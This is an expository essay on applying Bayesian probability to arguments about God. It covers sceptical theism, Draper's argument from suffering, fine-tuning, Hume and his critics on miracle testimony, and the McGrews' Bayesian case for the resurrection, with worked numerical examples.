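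Norton replies that the arguments for the axioms are circular. The premises of a valid proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion, so anyone who accepts the premises has already assumed the axioms. But this is true of every valid proof, including those in geometry, and people still learn from proofs because they can find the premises more obvious than the conclusion. Norton's examples of subjects to which probability does not apply come from cosmology and quantum physics. If he is right, probability may not apply to God either, but it also does not apply to many questions about the origin of the universe and how long the world will last.

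### A range of credences, or none

A person who finds every exact number arbitrary can use a range. In the usual version of this idea, she has a set of credences that obey the probability axioms, and she conditionalizes each of them. If her credences in theism run from 0.1 to 0.75 and she accepts Unwin's total Bayes factor of 2, they will run from 0.18 to 0.86 afterwards, so she will be more confident but no less vague. With a Bayes factor of 100, they would run from 0.92 to 0.997, and her vagueness would hardly matter.

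The range of prior credences should not be too wide. Someone might try to express complete ignorance by including every credence between 0 and 1. Whatever evidence she then gets, she will still have every credence between 0 and 1, because for any posterior there is a prior that leads to it. She could never learn anything about God. If she took the same attitude to whether a coin has two heads, she would learn nothing about the coin from twenty heads in a row. Norton objects to all such ranges, arguing that they are inadequate if they cannot imitate neutral support, and that if they can, they only disguise the fact that we have stopped using ordinary probabilities.

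Someone may also decline to have any credence in theism. Uniform epistemology permits this, but it is harder to do than it sounds. Let a be the probability of a successful prayer trial if God exists, and b the probability if not. If a person's credence in success is P(E), and her credences obey the axioms, her credence in theism has to be

P(G) = (P(E) − b) / (a − b).

Suppose a woman says she has no opinion about God, but agrees with Hannah that a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, and gives the trial a probability of 0.26. Her credence in theism is then (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.1. She can avoid having a credence in theism only if she also lacks at least one of the other three probabilities.

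The same holds in physics. Suppose a physicist professes to have no opinion of a theory. The theory gives a detector a 0.5 probability of finding a new particle, and she is sure the detector will find nothing if the theory is false. If she expects a discovery with probability 0.05, her credence in the theory is 0.1. A person who really has no credence in a hypothesis can still report how strongly the evidence supports it. She can tell others that a result is four times as likely if God exists as if God does not, and they can multiply their own odds by four.

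### When opinions converge

People with very different priors can come to agree if they get enough of the same evidence. Suppose that three people start with credences of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 in a hypothesis. They learn a series of facts, each four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The facts are independent of one another, both given the hypothesis and given its negation.

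| Facts learned | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

After one fact, the first and third people are slightly further apart than at the start, but after five they nearly agree. A fourth person with a prior of 0 would still be at 0. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Roughly, if two people give probability 0 to the same propositions and learn the same ever-growing body of evidence, each should be certain that their predictions will become as close as you like. Blackwell and Dubins did not show that this would happen soon.

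Miller describes arguments about God that rely on people's probabilities converging as they update on the same evidence. Timothy and Lydia McGrew, for example, argue that the evidence for the resurrection is strong enough to overcome any prior that is not absurdly low. The success of such arguments depends partly on the likelihoods, because people who disagree about those can move further apart on the same evidence. If a believer with a prior of 0.6 for theism thinks a fact is twice as likely if theism is true as if it is false, and a sceptic with a prior of 0.4 thinks it is half as likely, they will move to 0.75 and 0.25.

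Convergence can fail even when people agree about every likelihood. Earlier, Hannah divided her credence of 0.5 in theism equally between a God who helps in prayer trials and one who never does. Suppose Omar also has a credence of 0.5 in theism, but gives 0.45 to the God who helps and only 0.05 to the other. If every trial fails, both will eventually reject the God who helps. Hannah's credence in theism will fall towards one third, as before, while Omar's will fall towards 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. No further trial can bring them closer, because a God who never helps makes the same predictions about trials as no God at all. They would need a different kind of evidence, such as the order of the universe or a religious experience, and they might disagree about its likelihoods.

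Religious claims that make definite predictions do not have this problem. On 22 May 2011, everyone could see that Harold Camping's prophecy for the previous day had failed, and anyone whose credence in it had been below 1 had reason to abandon it. Physicists, however, have had Hannah and Omar's problem with quantum mechanics for about a century. Rival accounts of what the theory implies about reality, such as the view that every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, make the same predictions for nearly every feasible experiment. Physicists agree on the data but disagree about which account is true, largely because they disagree about which is simplest.

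## Likelihoods: what would God be expected to do?

Hannah could update on the prayer trial because she had probabilities for a benefit, 0.8 if God exists and 0.2 if not. Doctors can estimate such probabilities for a medical test by counting results among people who have the disease and people who don't. Nobody can count how often gods answer prayers, and an all-knowing being might have reasons that no human could guess. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can know how probable any evidence is if God exists. If they are right, nobody can conditionalize a credence in God on anything.

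### Draper's argument from pain and pleasure

Philosophers have mostly used this objection to reply to arguments from suffering. In 1989 Paul Draper compared theism with what he called the hypothesis of indifference, on which the condition of living things on earth does not result from the good or ill will of any non-human person. Most pain helps animals survive and reproduce or is a side effect of evolution. This is what we would expect if nobody were looking after animals, but a good God would have a reason to prevent pain even when it is biologically useful. Draper concluded that the facts about pain and pleasure are much more probable on indifference than on theism.

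In *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, Perrine and Wykstra describe a later version in which two long-lived aliens watch life evolve on earth. Natty believes there is nothing beyond the natural world, and Theo believes in God. Both have seen that most seedlings die young. When the first animals that can feel pain appear, Natty predicts they will die young at about the same rate. Theo is less sure, because God might care more about a sparrow than about a seedling. Natty turns out to be right, and the same thing happens at each later stage of evolution.

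Suppose Natty gives each prediction a probability of 0.9 and Theo gives it 0.6. Each successful prediction multiplies the odds in favour of Natty's view by 1.5, so four multiply them by about 5. Someone who began with equal credence in the two views, and considered no others, would end with a credence of about 0.16 in theism. Draper adds that theism might have other advantages that make up for this, though he doubts it.

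In *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, Howard-Snyder (1994) disputes the comparison itself by rejecting Draper's arguments for it one by one. Sceptical theists object that nobody is in a position to make the comparison.

### Sceptical theism

Sceptical theism is the view that we know too little about God's possible reasons to judge how probable the world's suffering would be if God existed. It developed in response to the philosopher William Rowe, who in 1979 described a fawn dying slowly in a forest fire, far from anyone. We cannot think of any good that requires the fawn's death, so Rowe inferred that there probably isn't one.

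Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that we are like a one-month-old baby trying to work out its parents' motives. Michael Bergmann has since put the point more exactly. He argues that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of are representative of all there are, or that the connections we know of between achieving a good and permitting an evil are representative either. The fawn's death might therefore be necessary for a good that nobody has thought of, or for a familiar good in a way that nobody understands.

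Bergmann and Peter van Inwagen apply the same reasoning to Draper's argument. Van Inwagen says that we are "not in a position to assign any epistemic probability" to the world's suffering on theism, and Bergmann says that no range narrower than 0 to 1 seems right. Some sceptical theists go further and say that suffering is no evidence against God. Climenhaga points out in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts* that this does not follow, because if we cannot tell whether suffering is less probable with God than without, we also cannot tell that it is equally probable either way.

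### Sober on the designer's aims

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, makes a related objection to arguments for a designer. He thinks that a hypothesis predicts observations only when combined with further assumptions, and that we need independent evidence for those assumptions. "Someone designed the human eye" does not make the eye's features probable or improbable until we add assumptions about what the designer wanted and was able to do. We can infer a watchmaker from a watch because we know a good deal about what people want and can make, but we know nothing comparable about a designer of living things. If we assumed that the designer wanted eyes exactly like ours, our only reason would be the eyes themselves.

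*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) replies that Sober's condition is too strict because it would rule out clearly valid everyday reasoning. On this view, the design argument can be tested and fails partly because it conflicts with the evidence. Sober's objection also has less force against theism than against an unspecified designer, because G describes God as perfectly good. That gives us some information about God's aims, although sceptical theists doubt that we can draw conclusions from it.

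### The price of not knowing

Defenders of the fine-tuning argument usually reason that conscious beings are valuable, so a good God would be fairly likely to make a universe that permits them. In *Sceptical theism undermines the fine-tuning argument. Mostly*, Donahue (2024) shows that Bergmann's claims undercut this step too. If the goods we know of may not be representative, there may be many unknown goods that God would prefer to conscious life. A consistent sceptical theist could not trust the impression that a universe containing only three argon atoms is no better than ours.

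Perry Hendricks, a sceptical theist, has tried to save the fine-tuning argument by basing it on resemblance to God. If God is a conscious agent, and things are good insofar as they resemble God, then the best worlds contain conscious agents. Donahue answers that the Holocaust, which destroyed conscious agents on a vast scale, would then be improbable if God exists. Hendricks's reasoning would therefore support a new version of the argument from suffering.

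Donahue finds one exception, Kirk Durston's argument for scepticism from the complexity of history. If Winston Churchill's mother had fallen asleep in a slightly different position on the night of his conception, someone else would have been born and the Second World War might have gone very differently. Durston concludes that we cannot tell whether history would have been better without a given evil. Donahue thinks this leaves the fine-tuning argument intact, because that argument only requires that God could make *some* world of free creatures that is good overall, and that ours may be one for all we know.

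Even so, the probability of the world's suffering if God exists would remain unknown, and Climenhaga argues that this makes the probability of God almost unknown too. In one of his examples, the credence in theism before considering suffering is 0.9, and the probability of the suffering is 0.1 without God and 0.001 with God. The posterior is then 9/109, or about 0.08. If the probability of the suffering with God could be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior could be anything from 0 to about 0.99. Further evidence can raise the upper limit but not the lower one, because zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero. Even if you prayed for a sign and the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, you could not say that God probably exists. Climenhaga considers this a strong reason to reject the view that the likelihood of suffering is completely unknown.

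Donahue replies with the example of an urn of coins, each with a different unknown bias. Someone flips either a coin from the urn or a fair coin, and it lands heads. Your friend Frank then tells you he saw the coin come from the urn. You should believe Frank, even though you had no idea how likely that coin was to land heads. Donahue suggests that we should therefore leave out any evidence whose likelihood we cannot judge. He concedes that if this is wrong, his attempt to reconcile sceptical theism with fine-tuning fails.

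The suggestion seems wrong. Leaving out a piece of evidence has the same effect as giving it a Bayes factor of 1, which means treating it as equally probable on both hypotheses. This is reasonable for the coin because you have no reason to expect a bias towards heads rather than tails, so the probability of heads averages one half over the coins in the urn, the same as for the fair coin. Giving suffering a Bayes factor of 1 would contradict Draper, and sceptical theists say that nobody knows enough to do that.

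### Averaging over what God might want

The same averaging works for any vague hypothesis. Divide theism into versions A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true if God exists. The probability axioms then imply that

P(E | G) = P(E | A₁) × P(A₁ | G) + P(E | A₂) × P(A₂ | G) + …

The likelihood of the God hypothesis is an average of the likelihoods of its versions, each weighted by P(A | G), the probability of that version if God exists. Detectives reason this way when they ask whether a burglar would have left the television behind. They do not know what the burglar wanted, but they can consider thieves who were after cash, jewellery or documents, and how common each kind is. Without the kind of independent evidence Sober asks for, the weights are less certain, but the average is still defined.

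Here is an example with invented numbers. Let E be the fact that suffering is about as common and as unevenly distributed as it is, given that there are creatures that can suffer. Suppose that E has a probability of 0.5 if God does not exist, and consider three aims God might have:

- **Happiness:** God wants creatures to be happy, and E has a probability of 0.1.
- **Growth:** God wants creatures to develop courage and compassion through hardship, and E has a probability of 0.8.
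- **Hidden purposes:** God is pursuing goods that no human being has thought of, and E has a probability of 0.5, the same as without God.

If the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the likelihood of E on theism is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.32. Dividing by 0.5 gives a Bayes factor of 0.64. The table shows the results for other weights.

| Weight on happiness | Weight on growth | Weight on hidden purposes | Probability of E if God exists | Bayes factor | Credence in God, starting from 0.5 |
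|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.55 |

The weights can even change whether suffering counts for or against God. But someone who accepted these likelihoods without knowing the weights would still know that the Bayes factor lies between 0.2 and 1.6, so a credence of 0.5 would move to somewhere between 0.17 and 0.62. The likelihoods are also open to dispute. If hardship of the kind we see does little for anyone's character, the 0.8 is too high. If no aim made E more probable than it would be without God, no choice of weights would make suffering evidence for God.

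Climenhaga suggests a more moderate sceptical theism, on which our ignorance of God's reasons makes the likelihood of suffering higher than we might have thought, without making it unknowable. In the table, moving half of the total weight from happiness to hidden purposes raises the Bayes factor from 0.42 to 0.82, so suffering is still evidence against God, but much weaker evidence.

### Swinburne's one half

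The fine-tuning argument also requires averaging over God's possible aims. Landsman (2015) reports in *The Fine-Tuning Argument* that Richard Swinburne sometimes gives life a probability of 1/2 if God exists, because we are ignorant of God's intentions. Suppose that the universe is certain to permit life if God wants happiness or growth, but has only a 0.001 chance of doing so if God has hidden purposes or does not exist. If hidden purposes have a weight of 0.5, the average probability given God's existence is just over 0.5, close to Swinburne's figure.

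Landsman, a mathematical physicist, argues that such a likelihood defeats the fine-tuning argument. Let L be the proposition that life exists. If L has a probability of at least 1/2 given God, then "God exists and so does life" is at least half as probable as "God exists". It also cannot be more probable than L, so

P(G) ≤ 2 × P(L).

Landsman takes the fine-tuning argument to assume that the prior probability of life is negligible. If so, the prior probability of God is negligible too.

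The inequality is correct, but defenders of the argument only need to assume that life is very improbable *without God*. P(L) also includes the probability that God exists and makes life. If the prior for God is 0.1, this is at least 0.05, which is not negligible. The inequality then only requires P(G) to be at most about 0.1, so the condition is met.

Landsman's other objection is that a kind creator would surely have made a universe well suited to life, rather than one that barely permits it. This is a reasonable point about likelihoods, but it requires the kind of judgement about God's preferences that sceptical theists refuse to make. *Fine-Tuning and Confirmation Theory* also points out that, on some natural ways of assigning probabilities, God is so unlikely to create a fine-tuned universe that fine-tuning does not support theism. This happens, for instance, if God is no more likely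 to choose constants that permit life than any others.

Anyone who uses both arguments must use the same weights for both. Suppose a woman gives hidden purposes a weight of 0.6, happiness 0.3 and growth 0.1. The probability of life if God exists is then about 0.4, and the Bayes factor for life is about 400. But life is also evidence about which aims God has, since it would be very improbable if God had hidden purposes. After she updates on life, the weights become about 0.75 for happiness, 0.25 for growth and almost nothing for hidden purposes. The Bayes factor for suffering then falls from 0.82 to 0.55. She therefore cannot use life as strong evidence for God and still rely on God's hidden purposes to explain suffering. Perrine and Wykstra, who defend a moderate sceptical theism, similarly argue that evidence can favour some versions of theism over others, and that this affects how well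 theism as a whole fits other facts.

On these numbers, the evidence from life easily outweighs the evidence from suffering, because I gave life only a one in a thousand chance without God. If life were nearly certain even without God, perhaps because there are very many universes, it would give her almost no evidence about God or God's aims, and only the Bayes factor of 0.82 for suffering would remain.

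### Evidence that everyone already has

Hannah assigned her likelihoods before the trial results came out. But everyone already knows that life and suffering exist, so people have to reconstruct the likelihoods they would have assigned without that knowledge, and Manley explains why they are likely to do this badly. Psychologists have found that people who know how something turned out judge that outcome to have been more probable than they otherwise would, even when asked to ignore what they know. People also think an event more likely after imagining it, and consider fewer alternatives when one possibility stands out. These errors are especially likely with theism, since an all-powerful being could have brought about an enormous range of worlds, most of which nobody will think of.

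Manley recommends picturing the alternatives concretely and using the goose principle to ask what the opposite observation would have shown. An atheist who thinks conscious life is no evidence for God should ask whether a lifeless universe, considered in the abstract, would have been evidence against God. A theist who thinks suffering is no evidence against God should ask whether discovering that all suffering has a clear point would have supported theism. If a sceptical theist answers yes, she has at least a rough idea of the likelihoods after all.

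The principle also applies to the size of the universe. The philosopher Gary Gutting denied that the vastness of the universe has any bearing on whether human beings have a special role in it. Manley asks what we would have thought if astronomers had confirmed the medieval picture, in which the heavens turn in perfect circles around the earth. That would surely have been some evidence for a designer, so a vast and mostly empty universe must be some evidence against one, though the principle does not determine how much.

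Gutting added that some versions of theism don't imply anything about the size of the universe. Versions that fit the evidence are easy to find, but Manley uses the example of extrasensory perception (ESP) to show that they don't stop the general hypothesis from losing credence. When ESP fails in the laboratory, its defenders sometimes say that it doesn't work under experimental conditions. This "shy" ESP fits the failures perfectly, but it was never very plausible. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.1 in ESP, divided into 0.09 for a kind that would show up in tests and 0.01 for the shy kind. Failed tests eliminate the 0.09 and raise the credence in shy ESP only to about 0.011, which is now the person's total credence in ESP.

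The same reasoning applies to versions of theism. If growth has a weight of 0.1 and God has a prior of 0.5, the credence that God exists and wants growth starts at 0.05. Taking suffering into account more than doubles that credence, to 0.11, but lowers the credence in theism as a whole from 0.5 to 0.30. Richard Otte has objected that Draper's argument does not apply to Christians whose specific doctrines already include the world's suffering. Perrine and Wykstra side with Draper, because a specific version of theism cannot be more probable than theism itself. A believer who adds doctrines to explain suffering has to give them a weight, and she should try to choose the one she would have given them before she knew about the suffering.

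### Whether a meteorite will strike tomorrow

Climenhaga tests the claim that we have no idea what God would allow by imagining that a meteorite strikes the earth tomorrow and kills most of the human race. This would be a great evil, so if the probability of the world's past evils given God is completely unknown, the probability of this one given God should be unknown too. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in God would then have to accept that the probability of the catastrophe could be anything from almost 0 to about 0.9, and so could not reasonably make plans for next week.

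She might answer that no such meteorite has struck in recorded history, so God evidently does not allow them often. This is sensible, but it uses past events to estimate what God will permit, so she can no longer claim that the likelihood is unknown. Complete ignorance of what God would do would justify an exemption for theological hypotheses, but it would also extend to her predictions about everything God could affect. If she is only partly ignorant, she can conditionalize with each of a range of likelihoods. Her credences in God may then span a very wide range, as they did for someone who did not know how to weigh the three aims. But she would use the same method for a burglar whose motives she did not know, so a wide range gives her no reason to treat God as an exception.

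## Miracle reports and the demand for stronger evidence

An exemption can also work against religion, as when someone holds that no testimony, however good, could make a miracle credible. The usual source for this idea is the Scottish philosopher David Hume's essay "Of Miracles", published in 1748 in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*.

### Hume's essay

Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. People accept that the dead stay dead because uniform experience supports it, and he called such experience a "proof" against any exception. Trust in witnesses also rests on experience of how often reports of that kind turn out to be true. In a miracle report, the two bodies of experience conflict, and the stronger should prevail. Hume concluded that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

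In the second half of the essay he argued that reports of religious miracles have never met this standard. He said that the witnesses have never been numerous, educated and honest enough, that people enjoy hearing about wonders, and that the stories come mostly from "ignorant and barbarous nations". He added that the miracles of rival religions count against one another.

Hume thought widespread testimony could establish some improbable events but not others. If authors in every language agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, he would accept it. If they agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, spent a month in her grave and then returned to rule for three years, he would conclude that someone had faked her death. And if people used such a story to support a new religion, he thought sensible readers should reject it "without farther examination".

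The religious setting of a miracle report can affect its Bayes factor. If founders of religions often invent wonders, a report from one of them is more probable without a miracle than a similar report from a disinterested stranger, so its Bayes factor is lower. How much lower depends on who the witnesses were and what they stood to gain. Refusing to examine these details amounts to giving every religious report a Bayes factor of 1.

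Miracle reports from incompatible religions weaken each other's support without cancelling it out. Suppose that two such religions each have a prior of 0.01, and that each has a miracle report 100 times as likely if that religion is true as if it is false. Either report alone would raise the credence in its religion to about 0.50, while both together would raise the credence in each religion to about 0.34.

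### What the maxim means

Let M be the proposition that a miracle happened, and t the proposition that someone reported it. After the report, M is more likely than not if and only if

P(M and t) > P(not-M and t).

For a miracle M to be more probable than not given a report t, the report together with the miracle must be more probable than the report without it, that is, P(M & t) > P(not-M & t). This follows from the definition of conditional credence, since dividing both sides by P(t) gives P(M | t) > P(not-M | t).

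The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), reads Hume's maxim this way and finds it correct but trivial, since it requires only that the testimony make the miracle more likely than not. Without defending Christianity, whose doctrines he says do not attract him, Earman objects that Hume wanted a general argument so that he would not have to examine particular cases. He also thinks that, on Hume's account of "proof", uniform experience gives a law of nature a probability of 1. Miracles would then have a prior probability of zero, and scientists could never learn from testimony that a supposed law has exceptions.

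Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, replies that Hume held no such view. In a 1761 letter, Hume wrote that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker, a clause that Earman omits. Millican also thinks the maxim has real content. On his reading, Hume compares how often a *kind* of testimony is false with how improbable the reported event is. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million, and a test for it is wrong one time in a thousand, whether or not the person is ill. A positive result would alarm most people, but the probability of having the disease is then only 1 in 1,002. A mistaken test is much less "miraculous" than the disease, so by Hume's maxim the patient should not believe the result.

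### Price's lottery

Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had arranged the publication of Bayes's essay, answered Hume in his *Four Dissertations* of 1767. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes the last dissertation as a direct probabilistic challenge to "Of Miracles". Price pointed out that people constantly, and rightly, believe very improbable things on slight testimony. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later worked out Price's lottery example in detail.

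Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that ticket 79 won. The prior for ticket 79 is 1 in 1,000, much lower than her error rate. Yet after her report, the credence that ticket 79 won should be 0.9. If it did win, she says so with probability 0.9. If another ticket won, she makes a mistake with probability 0.1, but that probability is spread over 999 wrong numbers, so she says "79" with probability of only about 0.0001. The Bayes factor is therefore about 9,000.

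Price concluded that an honest witness's general reliability carries over to whatever she reports, however improbable. Laplace's other example shows that this goes too far. An urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who mistakes the colour one time in ten reports that a white ball was drawn. If the ball is black, her only possible error is to report white, so the Bayes factor is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the credence that the ball is white should be 1 in 112.

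Millican accepts that the lottery refutes the maxim as he reads it. He adds the example of a BBC report that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the 1967 Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. The BBC makes mistakes far more often than such a win happens, but it would hardly ever make that particular mistake. Millican therefore revises the maxim to say that testimony can establish a miracle only if a report of that kind, supposing the miracle did not happen, would be even less probable than the miracle.

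Earman thinks some miracle reports resemble the lottery and others the urn, depending on the details. When people hope for a particular wonder, one false report is much more likely than the rest, as with the white ball. Millican makes a similar point about a man watching a misty Scottish loch at twilight, who is much more likely to mistake a log for a monster than the reverse.

Until 1768, Hume's text stated that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to a Probability". He then changed this to say only that none ever *had*. Earman thinks Price may have prompted the change but finds the evidence unclear. Earman also criticises Hume for neglecting the probability theory of his time. Debunking Christianity's *In Defense of David Hume Part 6* (2018) quotes a defender of Hume who calls this criticism unfair, because Bayes's essay came out fifteen years after Hume's and remained obscure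 even then.

### Five witnesses

In 1838 the English mathematician Charles Babbage argued that enough independent witnesses can outweigh any improbability. Take a miracle with prior odds of one to a billion against. Five witnesses report it, and each report is 100 times as likely if the miracle happened as if it did not. If the reports are independent, both given the miracle and given its absence, the Bayes factors multiply:

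1/1,000,000,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 10.

The odds are now ten to one in favour, a credence of about 0.91.

Earman adds that the witnesses need not be reliable in the ordinary sense. Suppose each would report the miracle with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.6 if it did not. Such witnesses are very credulous, but each report has a Bayes factor of 1.5, so 52 independent reports would make the miracle more likely than not.

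If all five witnesses are repeating what one person told them, their reports count as a single report with a Bayes factor of 100, and the odds are still ten million to one against the miracle. Even a small probability of a shared source greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose each witness is certain to report the miracle if it happened and has a 0.01 chance of reporting it if it did not. If they share a source and no miracle happened, the probability that all five report it is 0.01.

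| Chance of a shared source | Combined Bayes factor | Odds on the miracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 10 to 1 in favour |
| 1 in a million | about 99 million | about 10 to 1 against |
| 1 in a thousand | about 100,000 | about 10,000 to 1 against |
| certain | 100 | 10 million to 1 against |

The miracle remains more likely than not only if the chance of a shared source is below about 1 in 11 million. This supports Millican's main criticism of Earman, who sees no difficulty in principle in arranging for independent witnesses. Millican answers that we also have to *know* that they are independent. He thinks that when members of one religion report a miracle that favours it, collusion or a common influence will almost always be more probable than the miracle.

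In practice Earman is nearly as sceptical as Hume. Many people say that aliens have abducted them, but he would not believe it even if hundreds of millions said so. Television and the press influence what people report, so the reports are not independent. He also suspects that, in an atmosphere of collective hysteria, people are no more likely to report an abduction when one has happened than when none has. Pieces of a flying saucer would impress him, though. He calls this a personal opinion, which only detailed investigation could support.

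The demand for extraordinary evidence is older than Hume's essay. Peter Annet, who attacked the resurrection stories in the 1740s, wrote that an extraordinary history needs "more than common proof". He was right, because the ordinary rule for updating requires stronger evidence when the prior is low. If the odds that a neighbour has bought a dog are one to ten, one witness with a Bayes factor of 100 makes them ten to one in favour. By the same rule, a miracle with prior odds of one to a billion needs a combined factor of ten billion to reach ten to one.

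### The McGrews on the resurrection

The best-known attempt to apply these rules to a miracle is by Timothy and Lydia McGrew (2009), in *The Argument from Miracles*. They estimate Bayes factors for three pieces of evidence about the resurrection of Jesus:

- The women's reports of the empty tomb and of seeing Jesus have a factor of 100.
- Thirteen disciples testified that they had seen him and were willing to die for it. Each has a factor of 1,000, so together they have a factor of 10³⁹, a 1 followed by 39 zeros.
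- The conversion of Paul, who had persecuted Christians, has a factor of 1,000.

The product is 10⁴⁴, which would turn a prior of 10⁻⁴⁰ into a credence of about 0.9999. The McGrews claim only that the evidence is strong enough to overcome a prior that low. They do not say that the prior is 10⁻⁴⁰ or estimate a final probability, which would depend on all the other evidence about God.

The calculation assumes that the Gospels and Acts are as trustworthy about ordinary matters as other ancient histories, and that they record what the disciples claimed to have seen. The McGrews grant that we learn little from it if these assumptions are false. In a note of September 2025, they withdrew a claim that scholars widely agree about what the disciples testified. They now strongly doubt that most liberal and sceptical scholars would accept the second assumption, but they defend it on other grounds.

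Almost all of the 10⁴⁴ comes from treating the thirteen disciples as independent, although they knew one another and had weeks to talk. The statistician William Kruskal advised, "Do not multiply lightly," and the Victorian logician John Venn warned that one can rarely rule out collusion among witnesses.

The McGrews agree that the disciples' testimony was almost certainly not independent, but argue that this strengthens their case. People who had really seen Jesus would be more likely to encourage one another to stand firm than liars, who would have little reason to follow each other to execution. If the disciples were lying, news of one's death should also have frightened the others into giving up the story. Vague religious enthusiasm would not be enough to explain their testimony either, since they claimed to have touched Jesus and eaten with him.

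This is a reasonable argument against a conspiracy. *Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy?* (2025) models the same question mathematically, accounting for the number of witnesses and how long they kept to their story. But witnesses can be sincere and mistaken. When reports are not independent, each new one needs a Bayes factor that takes the earlier ones into account, and the McGrews give the formula for this. To reach 10³⁹, the thirteenth disciple's testimony must still be 1,000 times more likely if the resurrection happened than if it did not, even given that twelve of his friends already proclaim it. If the first disciple's testimony has a factor of 1,000 and each of the others has a factor of 10, the combined factor is 10¹⁵.

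The McGrews also argue that far-fetched rival explanations do little to help the sceptic. They imagine one that has one chance in a million of being true if there was no resurrection, but would guarantee the evidence if it were true. They say that this makes no significant difference to the Bayes factor if the resurrection makes the evidence fairly probable. But the evidence would then have a probability of at least one in a million without the resurrection, so the Bayes factor could not be more than a million, far below 10³⁹. A factor of 10³⁹ requires all rival explanations together, including any nobody has thought of, to give the disciples' testimony a probability of no more than 10⁻³⁹. It is hard to see how anyone could be so sure about the psychology of a small group of people in the first century.

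A number like 10³⁹ is not in itself a sign of a flawed argument, though a commenter in an online discussion, *A Bayesian Argument for the Resurrection of Jesus*, thought it was. Someone who reads out the order of a shuffled pack of cards can provide a Bayes factor of more than 10⁶⁸ for that order. As in Price's lottery, she could make a huge number of different mistakes, and none is more likely than the others. The disciples' testimony is different, because if they were mistaken, they could easily all have made the same mistake for the same reason.

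### Dwindling probabilities

The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks the historical argument for Christianity is weak for a different reason. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) he divides it into six steps: God exists; God would want to reveal something to humanity; Jesus's teachings fit the central claims of Christianity; Jesus rose from the dead; by raising him, God endorsed his teachings; and the central claims are therefore true. Plantinga assigns the first step a probability of 0.9 and each later step a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The product is a little over 0.21, so the other five steps average about 0.75. Since he considers these figures generous, he concludes that the argument cannot support serious belief.

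Plantinga's multiplication is correct, and nobody should be more confident of the resurrection, understood as an act of God, than of God's existence. The McGrews object that he estimates the probability of theism before considering the evidence for the resurrection, then treats that estimate as a limit on credences that take the evidence into account.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.1 in theism and thinks that if God exists, there is one chance in a thousand that God raised Jesus. Her prior for the resurrection is then 0.0001. Suppose also that the historical evidence is a million times as likely if the resurrection happened as if it did not. After she updates, her credence in the resurrection is about 0.990 and her credence in theism is about 0.991. The evidence has raised the probability of both, though the resurrection is still no more probable than theism.

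Thomas Crisp revived Plantinga's argument in 2009 in a form that allows for this. He pointed out that a high credence in the resurrection requires a high credence in theism, so if theism starts at about 0.5, the evidence must be much more probable if God exists than if not. Crisp doubted that it is, because the bare claim that a god exists implies almost nothing about what that god would do. He thought the Bayes factor for theism was either impossible to judge or not far above 1, and even a factor of 2 would only raise theism from 0.5 to 0.67. He eventually put the probability of theism on all the evidence between 0.7 and 0.9.

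Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, replies that we can often judge a ratio without knowing its two parts. She imagines that she has never heard of Croatia and receives an email from a Croatian called Ante Tiric, who wants to discuss philosophy. She has no idea how likely Croatians are to write to her. By Crisp's reasoning, the email should hardly raise her credence that there are any Croatians, and so she should doubt that Ante wrote it. This would be absurd, because the email is good evidence that Ante exists, and therefore that Croatians do.

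McGrew uses the same example to argue that people need not establish theism before they consider miracles. The atheist philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that miracle reports could give atheists and agnostics hardly any reason to believe in God, and some Christian theologians agree that only prior evidence of God can make a miracle credible. But the woman in the example began with a credence of only 0.1 in God, and under the ordinary rules theism does not have to reach any threshold before miracle reports can count.

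The email is a more favourable case than the resurrection, because McGrew already knows that there are many countries and that people in them send emails. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about gods. The Bayes factor for theism depends on the strength of the historical evidence and on how likely God would be to raise Jesus. For the woman, the factor is about 1,000. If she thought God had only a one-in-a-million chance of raising Jesus, the same evidence would give theism a factor of 2, the figure Crisp was willing to allow. Starting from his prior of 0.5, her credence in theism would rise to 0.67, and her credence in the resurrection from one in two million to 0.33.

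## Belief in God without argument: Plantinga and Alston

The McGrews and Crisp disagree about how far historical evidence should raise a credence in God. Alvin Plantinga thinks most believers need no such evidence. He compares belief in God to a memory of this morning's breakfast, which is rational even though nobody argues their way to it. If the comparison holds, there may seem to be nothing to apply Bayes' theorem to.

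### Properly basic beliefs

A belief is basic for a person if she does not base it on other beliefs, and properly basic if it is rational for her to hold it in that way. In *Is Belief in God Properly Basic?*, Plantinga contrasts his belief that 72 × 71 = 5,112, which he works out from simpler sums, with his belief that he had breakfast, which he remembers.

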